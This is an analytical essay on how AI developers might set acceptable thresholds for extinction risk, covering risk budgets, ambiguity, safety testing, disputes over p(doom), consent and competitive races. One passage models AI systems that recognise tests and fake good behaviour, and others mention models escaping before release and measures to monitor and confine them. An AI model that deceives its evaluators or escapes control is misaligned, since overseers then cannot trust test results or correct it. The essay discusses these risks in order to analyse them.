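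*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar budget for AI developers, who would divide a limited amount of risk among the capabilities they wanted to build. A company keen on coding might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. If it could not control a risk well enough to stay within the limit, it would have to pause development. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, and they found that no AI developer had explicitly set one for itself.

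They prefer to express the limit as a risk per unit of time, such as a year. That makes sense for economic damage, which society can repair before the next year's allowance begins. Extinction can't be repaired, and its risk accumulates each time the allowance renews. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% a month would let a single company run a total risk of 21% in two years.

A developer with a total risk budget of 2% would have to define the outcome and period it covers, estimate each model's risk before building it, and keep a running total of the risk used. It could divide the budget unevenly. Thirty minor updates at 0.01% each would use about 0.3%, leaving enough for five major releases at about 0.34% each. The total would also have to include risks from training and internal use, since a model might escape before its release. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a version for AI risks in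 general that divides a budget among data, hardware and models and continuously re-estimates how much each is using.

The hardest part of keeping a risk budget would be counting risks that turned out harmless. After 34 safe releases, the danger from them has passed, and a 2% risk on the 35th looks no worse than it did on the first. But a company that resets its total to zero after each success is back to judging each release separately against a threshold. It has a good reason to keep counting the earlier risks, because it took them to gain benefits it now has, and the remaining benefits justify only the rest of the budget. If a later model was likely to be far more valuable than expected, the company could argue for a larger budget, but it should have to do so openly before the release.

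Budgets that companies set separately would also add up. Five companies with independent budgets of 2% each would create a total risk of 9.6%. To keep the industry's total to 2%, each would have to stay below about 0.4%, and if each made 35 releases, the average limit per release would be about one in 8,700. Somebody would have to divide the total among competitors, check their estimates and reserve a share for new companies. This would also require a common way of measuring risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making different developers' limits comparable as an unsolved problem.

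*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows a possible answer from banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. A coordinator would score each model by its computing power, its autonomy and its reach into other systems, and would require stronger safeguards for models with higher scores. The coordinator would measure autonomy and reach relative to the leading models of the day, so a model's score could fall because a more autonomous one had appeared. That is reasonable for comparing companies at a given moment, but a budget for total risk would need a fixed scale, because an old model does not become less dangerous when a newer one overtakes it.

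## When the odds are not known

To keep a risk budget, a developer would have to estimate the danger from each model as a number. Outside a thought experiment, nobody supplies that number, and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more. A person with a threshold of 5% can't apply it until they decide which estimate to compare it with.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in the second. The player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches.

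Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the first urn. This is hard to reconcile with expected value. A player who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they must think the same about black. But every ball in the second urn is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%, and no estimate of its contents can explain both preferences.

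Economists call not knowing the odds ambiguity, and the dislike of it ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which can apply even when the odds are known, as when someone refuses to stake their savings on a coin toss. Ellsberg thought a sensible person might still prefer the first urn after noticing the conflict. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that the player could toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on. This gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains, so the player has no reason to avoid that urn.

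Raiffa's coin toss works because the player can bet on either colour. The developer of a dangerous machine can't bet on extinction, so a coin toss can't turn the unknown risk of launching into a known one. Raiffa's reply therefore leaves open whether ambiguity should make a developer more cautious.

### The average or the worst case

Suppose a machine's risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The chance that a single launch ends in extinction is the average, 10%, so someone who maximizes expected value should treat this machine exactly like one with a known risk of 10%.

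In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows for ambiguity aversion. The chooser works out each option's expected value under all the odds they find plausible, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. For this machine, that means acting as if the risk were 19%.

| Threshold | Act on the average | Act on the worst case | Act after a test that reveals the risk |
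|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 5% | Stop | Stop | Proceed if the risk is 1% |
| 15% | Proceed | Stop | Proceed if the risk is 1% |
| 20% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

A developer with a threshold of 5% would stop under either rule. A test that revealed the true risk would let the developer proceed half the time, at a risk of 1%, so the overall chance of extinction would be 0.5%. If refusing is worth 100 units, a threshold of 5% means that success is worth about 105.3. Launching without a test is then worth 94.7, and testing first is worth 102.1. The test is worthless to people with thresholds below 1% or above 19%, because they would do the same thing whatever the result. Someone with a threshold of 10% could not decide without the test, and gains the most from it, 5 units.

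A less reliable test may not help at all. If it identifies the true risk 80% of the time, a reassuring result leaves a one-in-five chance that the risk is 19%. The average risk is then 4.6%, just low enough to proceed. At 75% accuracy, the average would be 5.5%, and the developer would have to stop even after a reassuring result. A strict worst-case chooser, who won't put odds on the two possibilities, would ignore both tests because neither completely rules out a 19% risk.

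The worst-case rule is inflexible, and it also depends on someone deciding which odds are plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom above 95%, and if his estimate counts as plausible, hardly any machine could pass.

The worst-case rule can also favor launching, because refusing can have a worst case too. Suppose the risk of extinction from other dangers is probably 1%, but has a one-in-ten chance of being 25%, and that a successful machine would remove those dangers. On average, refusing is worth 96.6 units and launching 94.7, so a person who acts on averages would refuse. But the worst case is worth 75 for refusing and 85.3 for launching, so a person who follows the worst-case rule would launch.

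When estimates are far apart, the highest one can largely determine their average. Five equally credible estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% average about 12%, but without the highest the average drops to 2.8%. For someone with a threshold of 5%, the decision depends on whether to believe a single forecaster. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

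The spread of possible risks is more informative than their average, and a wide spread is a good reason to look for a test. But it can't replace the average in a decision about a single launch. A machine that is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 19% risk of extinction has an even chance of being fairly safe, but its overall chance of killing everyone is still 10%.

### Learning from safety tests

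In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know the risk but can learn about it. When AGI first exists, the risk of launching it is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer considers all seven equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then lowers the true risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. The developer tests the system each time this work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five.

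By the time of the first test, safety work has brought the average risk down from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the average drops to about 24%, because safer systems are more likely to pass. If it fails, the average rises to about 64%.

These tests are good at exposing terrible systems but poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk is 18 times as likely to pass as one with a 95% risk, but only 1.125 times as likely as one with a 20% risk. A developer with a threshold of 15% would need to tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If the two were considered equally likely at first and the risk stayed the same from test to test, it would take about six passes in a row to make 10% twice as likely as 20%.

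Testing lets a developer replace a fixed launch date with a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy involves a short wait on average, because safety progress and new information both come fastest soon after AGI arrives. If the system was fairly safe to begin with, the developer typically launches within a year or two. A developer who tests does better than one who starts from the same seven possibilities and never tests, sometimes by launching sooner and sometimes by launching at a lower risk. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly, Bostrom says, because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

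The model also assumes that dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), some researchers worry that AI systems could fake good behaviour during testing and pursue different goals after release. Suppose the three most dangerous kinds of system in Bostrom's model could recognise tests and always passed them. A pass would then reassure the developer but raise the average from 40% to 41%, while a failure would lower it to 31%.

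### When the safety argument may be wrong

A test result tells a developer something about the risk only if the reasoning that connects the two is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when someone calculates a very small risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

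A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk, so the total risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report.

Assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

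An argument can fail in its calculations, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. Its model can leave something out, as the Castle Bravo bomb designers' model did. Its background theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

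The supernova argument for the safety of the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%. That is far larger than the upper limit on the risk that the argument was meant to establish, one in 500 million for each year of running the collider. Some physicists have given much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should judge such claims, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. People make mistakes too often for a figure like that to be the actual risk. It can only mean that, if the physics is right, the danger is negligible.

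Independent arguments make a safety case much more reliable. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, co-written by Mangano, for combining arguments in this way. It gives reasons why the black holes would decay, why they would keep their electric charge if they didn't, and why they would grow too slowly to matter even if both of those arguments failed.

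Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be mistaken. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The correction hardly affects a risk that is already large. In their example, it might change 10% to 10.001%. It matters for AI if a developer claims that a model is extremely safe. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the company's figure.

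Doubt also lowers very high estimates. Someone might have an argument that superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone, but think the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong and put the risk at 5% if it is. Their p(doom) should then be about 71%, which is well short of near certainty but still far above most thresholds.

### The dispute over p(doom)

The formula needs a figure for the chance that the argument is wrong, and for AI that figure will be a guess. As part of a broader case against p(doom), Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. They think governments should ask for evidence when they hear a p(doom), just as everyone would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

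A probability can be based on past records, theory or personal judgment. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of whether people will lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

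A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't prove much about their estimates for events as rare as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. A judge using a common scoring method would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell this forecaster apart from a perfect one. Forecasters who greatly exaggerate tiny risks can therefore keep excellent records. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to enter AI safety or forecasting, which would push estimates of AI risk up.

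The same complaints returned in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% reached the general public. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging experts' figures only turns many baseless numbers into one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. He thinks AI researchers should explain how things could go wrong without giving a probability.

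Benthall (2026) argues in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that to calculate a risk, an analyst has to identify the hazard, the things exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. He considers "AI" too vague to be the hazard, and he can't see which outcomes are supposed to be "similarly bad" to extinction.

Benthall's problem is the easiest to fix, because a forecaster can define the outcome and the kind of system. Gold's is partly about communication. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, sympathises with Gold's objection, although he was writing on LessWrong, where people often exchange such figures. Most probabilities that ordinary people meet, such as the chance of rain or of dying in surgery, come from an established procedure, so they assume that an AI researcher's figure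 does too. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who gives a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed, which would anger the client even if the guess was honest.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more serious objection, but it applies only to the use of forecasts in public policy. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so a developer deciding whether to launch a machine could accept their whole argument and still need an estimate.

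Defenders of p(doom) point out that people have to make decisions even when the odds are unknown. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA had too few shuttle launches to calculate the risk from past failures, so estimates relied on judgment. Managers said they were aiming for a risk of one in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were roughly right. A rule against rough estimates would have deprived NASA of its best warning.

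But the shuttle engineers knew the machine and had watched parts of it fail, while AI researchers who estimate the risk from superintelligence are judging a machine that doesn't exist yet. The shuttle example shows that unproven estimates can reflect real knowledge, but not how much knowledge anyone's p(doom) reflects.

Numbers also make beliefs easier to compare. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long attack on such forecasts, Pinker (2026) notes that this would make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2028. The comparison makes Alexander's view sound odd, but it also clarifies what he means, and it would not have been possible if he had only called extinction "a real possibility". Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public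 debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. A direct bet on extinction would be no better, because nobody could collect the winnings if extinction happened.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and work on safety at the same time. Few published p(doom) figures therefore isolate the risk that a particular launch would add, which is the risk a developer has to compare with a threshold.

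Gowers tried to reach a view without starting from a number. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He had long avoided the subject, partly because he feared what he would feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

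Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first think about the issue, the next contains the standard replies, and the one above that contains the answers to those replies. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks his arguments from that time belong mostly to the bottom layer. He is too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular view, but he hopes that people who dismiss the danger for bottom-layer reasons will realise that they need answers to the standard replies.

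This is a good way to find out whether a low estimate depends on an argument that others have already answered. But it doesn't produce a probability, so someone with a threshold would still have to turn their judgment of the arguments into one.

### From "nobody knows" to "it is fine"

Some people commit what *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023) calls the "safe uncertainty fallacy". They say that the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, then conclude that everything will be fine.

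Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw where they would lead. Cowen thought that people who argue at length about AI convince themselves its future is more predictable than it is, and lean towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that works. He called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and wanted society to go ahead with AI.

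Alexander tests Cowen's argument on a case with no precedent, in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, and that uncertainty would not reassure anyone. He then considers several ways to rescue the argument.

One argument from history is that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has wiped out humanity. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and each time the predecessor died out. The risk from AI is close to zero judging by the first record and close to 100% judging by the second. Both records are shaky evidence. If an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to count it in the first, and the second may not apply because AI is not a species descended from ours. Anyone who prefers one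 record has to explain why AI belongs in it.

Another defence is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so if there were a hundred, it would have about a 1% chance. But there is no reason to assume the outcomes are equally likely, and by this logic anyone could lower the risk from the starship just by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. The last defence treats anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares it to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done the studies.

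Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. For a person totally uncertain whether AI would kill everyone, enslave everyone or make everyone rich, the three probabilities would add up to 150%. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which was his own complaint about the list of a hundred. Total ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, whether 50% or zero.

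"Nobody knows, so it will be a disaster" is no better an argument than "nobody knows, so it will be fine." Cowen has a fair point that people usually place too much confidence in their own long chains of reasoning about a new technology. This is a reason to move extreme estimates towards the middle, such as from 99% to 70% in the earlier example, but not to lower them so far that a developer could safely ignore the danger.

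### Who has to prove what

When people can't agree on the odds, they often argue about who should have to prove their case. Price thinks the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Courts require the prosecution to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack. Wrongly dismissing a danger to eight billion people would be far worse, so Price believes that those who want to set the danger aside need an exceptionally strong argument. He criticises the journal *Nature*, which in 2023 dismissed talk of an AI doomsday without giving one.

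In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justifying probabilities on people who call for restrictions, because governments should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked, fairly, how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

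The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different acts. A government that forbids companies to publish their models must justify the restriction to them, and a company that launches a machine that might kill everyone must justify the risk it imposes on the whole world. Doubt about the numbers makes both the ban and the launch harder to justify.

A threshold determines how strong the evidence has to be. The developer should launch the machine whose risk is either 1% or 19% only if they are sure enough that the lower figure is right.

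| Threshold | Confidence needed that the risk is 1%, not 19% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 22% |

If the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 2%, the developer has to be almost certain that the machine is one of the safer kind, but if it is 15%, critics have to show that the machine is probably dangerous. People who disagree about the burden of proof may therefore agree about the evidence and differ only in how much they want the benefits.

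Price's own standard is far stricter. He estimates that about one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't weigh benefits, so his limit is hard to defend as a threshold for a machine that might cure most diseases. It works better as a level below which a risk doesn't need investigating. The median estimate of the tournament's most sceptical group, 0.38%, is 38,000 times that level, so even readers who think it is greatly exaggerated have reason to take the risk seriously.

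Some precautions are worth taking even if the probability of extinction is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The News International reports that in September 2026 they did not respond directly to the 10% figure. They proposed monitoring and confining AI systems, using AI to defend against AI attacks, and preparing hospitals, power stations and other vital services to recover from such attacks, alongside work on the systems' goals.

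Precautions that sacrifice some of a successful machine's benefits are worth taking only if the risk of extinction is high enough. For example, a measure that would halve the risk but sacrifice 1% of those benefits is worth taking only if the risk is above about 2%. The decision to launch depends even more on the size of the risk. A developer who launches without giving a figure is still acting as if the risk were below their threshold.

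## Who bears the risk, and what rivals will do

The developers in these examples compare a risk with their own threshold, but the machine would endanger everyone else too. If a developer who would accept 15% launches a machine with a 10% risk, people who would accept only 1% face the same 10%.

### Consent and the right to refuse

In medicine, a doctor explains the risks of an operation and the patient decides whether to have it. Häggström finds it plausible, at first glance, that Altman would need the same informed consent from everyone whose life he puts at risk. But he doubts the medical rule can work for technologies that affect the whole planet, such as geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

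He takes the difficulty from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person affected by a project could refuse it, one objector could stop any large project, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would end. If some people could not refuse, they would bear a risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks nobody should call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

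Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition is met today. He also thinks the companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because success would transform every part of society. But even if American voters authorised an American company in a national election, children, who have the most years to lose, and people in countries such as Brazil or Nigeria would face the same danger without a vote.

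How a group decides can matter as much as any member's attitude to risk. Suppose five people have thresholds of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

| Who decides | Highest risk that can go ahead |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a veto | 0% |
| A majority | 5% |
| A planner who averages the five thresholds | 17% |
| Anyone may act alone | 60% |

AI development is closest to the last row, because a company that can build a dangerous system mostly doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

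### Who gains from haste

Thresholds differ partly because people would gain and lose different amounts. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Age matters a great deal when people can wait. Bostrom's approximate rule for waiting can be applied to one person by replacing the average death rate with that person's own chance of dying that year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year should want to launch once the risk has fallen to 50%. A healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying should want to wait until it has fallen to about 1%.

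Income also affects how much risk a person should accept. On Jones's figures with γ at 2, an average American should accept a risk of up to 14% for infinite wealth. Someone with a quarter of that income has a utility of 3 instead of 6, so their limit is 57%. For someone with four times the average income, it is under 4%. These limits assume that everyone shares in the wealth. If the poorer person had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving any, their limit would fall from 57% to 12%.

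Bostrom adds that people in poor countries probably have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch earlier than one who weighs everyone's gains equally.

One objection is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life and gain little from more years. If so, the young would have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years at 80 seem unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, some of which a successful machine might cure. Even now, many old people want more time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

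These claims are about what would benefit people, and Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards. A developer who cites the poor as a reason to hurry should therefore ask them what they want, and should have a credible plan for sharing the gains.

Developers also have their own reasons to hurry. Bostrom mentions profit, influence and glory, which might go disproportionately to those who take part in a successful launch. Suppose success is worth 105 units to an ordinary person and 125 to a developer, and the baseline is worth 100 to both. The ordinary person's threshold is just under 5%, and the developer's is 20%. The developer has good reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but they would still accept a higher risk than the ordinary person would.

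### When a rival would build it anyway

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 2% risk of killing everyone, and its system carries a 10% risk. The developer should refuse to launch it. But suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 20% risk.

| Systems launched | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Only the developer's | 10% |
| Only the rival's | 20% |
| Both | 28% |

If the developer's system would replace the rival's, launching it cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The replacement might happen if the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a second. If both systems launch, humanity has to survive both. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the developer has raised the risk from 20% to 28%.

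The developer may not know which will happen. If *q* is the chance that launching first stops the rival, the total risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 0.2

This is below 20% only if *q* is above about 44%. The developer also has to be right about the rival's plans. If the rival had less than a 50% chance of launching, refusing would be safer, even if going first were certain to stop the rival.

A developer might also make a rival's system safer by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes this as a founding idea of his company. He argues that a careful company can make AI safer overall because competitors copy its safety practices. In the example with two launches, the developer's influence would have to lower the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% just to offset the 10% risk from the developer's own launch.

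Amodei's evidence comes largely from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is good evidence that practices spread, but it doesn't show that they nearly halve a competitor's risk. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

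The belief that others will build anyway can keep a stated threshold from having any effect. A developer can announce a limit of 2% and still launch at 10% if it thinks a rival's system would be riskier. The rival may reason the same way. If each company trusts its own safety work more than its competitor's, each may put its own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%. Both then launch, believing they have made the world safer, even though they would have avoided the danger altogether if both had refused.

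Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Häggström describes a similar pattern in the industry's history. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. The newer companies added to the number of competitors without replacing the older ones. Häggström thinks this reasoning may explain the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it.

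A developer who set a 2% threshold but accepts a 10% risk when a rival is certain to impose 20% isn't necessarily being inconsistent. The 2% threshold assumed that nobody else would build, but now the alternative is a 20% risk. To keep the threshold meaningful, the developer could publish two limits, one for when there are no rivals and one for when a particular rival is sure to launch. The second should come with evidence that the developer's launch would stop the rival or make its system much safer.

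### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who try to respect a threshold can misjudge a system. Suppose five companies can launch the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five refrain is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one launches it is 67%.

If five companies can each build the system alone, the decision falls to whichever is most optimistic, even if all five are competent and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles an auction in which nobody is sure what an item is worth, and the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated it most.

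| Rule | Chance of launching the dangerous system |
|---|---|
| Any one company may launch | 67% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 5.8% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% |

The same arithmetic is an argument against giving each company a veto. If the system were safe, and each company had a 20% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, requiring all five to agree would block it 67% of the time. This is Hansson's problem on a small scale. A majority rule keeps the chance of either mistake, building a dangerous system or blocking a safe one, below 6%.

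Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by sharing their evidence or accepting a vote. A company that can't arrange a vote can still ask why four capable competitors have held back, and demand stronger evidence before it acts. If each company cut its chance of error from 20% to about 4.4%, the chance that any of them launched would fall to 20%.

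A vote gives much less protection if the companies tend to make the same mistake. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they might all be wrong together 20% of the time, and a majority would then approve the dangerous system as often as a single company would. It may therefore be more useful to ask for independent tests than for more votes.

### A model of the race

Rivalry can also make each system more dangerous, because companies may cut safety work to finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would cause no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

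A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so victory would be worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up gives way if

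*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which is true as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40%.

If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*n* × *e*), again capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest possible capability. The table gives the risks when *μ* is 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

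| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Average risk if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these cases. More surprisingly, giving teams information about their competitors also raises it, because a leader who can see a competitor close behind has to cut safety sharply to stay ahead. The risk is lower when skill matters more than cutting corners (a higher *μ* in the model).

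The model makes the race harsher than it needs to be by assuming that only one team can win, no team can withdraw, and the teams can't make agreements. It explains well why careful people might take risks they dislike, but it can't show that they have no alternative.

### Promising to stop if others do

A developer who fears that others would build anyway can promise to stop if they stop. To see when that would work, suppose there are two companies, and whichever launches first prevents the other from launching. If both continue, each has an even chance of being first, so the average risk is 15%.

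| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 0% | 20% |
| Developer continues | 10% | 15% |

Häggström compares the companies' conduct to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The table describes a different game, in which a developer who cares only about survival should continue if the rival continues and stop if the rival stops. This developer gives up nothing by promising to stop if the rival does, but the same promise is a sacrifice for a developer who mainly wants the money or the glory of finishing first.

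The promise is useful only if the developer can tell whether the rival has stopped, but in this example the evidence needn't be very strong. If *c* is the chance that the rival is secretly continuing, stopping carries a risk of 20% × *c*, and continuing carries a risk of 10% × (1 − *c*) + 15% × *c*. Stopping is safer as long as *c* is below two-thirds.

The developer needs stronger evidence that the rival won't cheat if it also fears what the rival would do with a safe system. If it thinks a safe victory for the rival would be half as bad as extinction, it should stop only if the chance of cheating is below about 29%. Disputes over verification can therefore be partly about how bad it would be for the other side to win.

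That fear is prominent in Amodei's reasoning about China. In his September essay, quoted in Ronacher's *P(doom)* (2026), he warns that if the United States held back under an agreement and China broke it, China might achieve geopolitical dominance. He concludes that any agreement must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be militarily decisive. A less reliable agreement could still be worth having for someone concerned only about extinction.

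### The pacing proposals of 2026

During 2026, the leading companies began to discuss slowing down together. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had suggested an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

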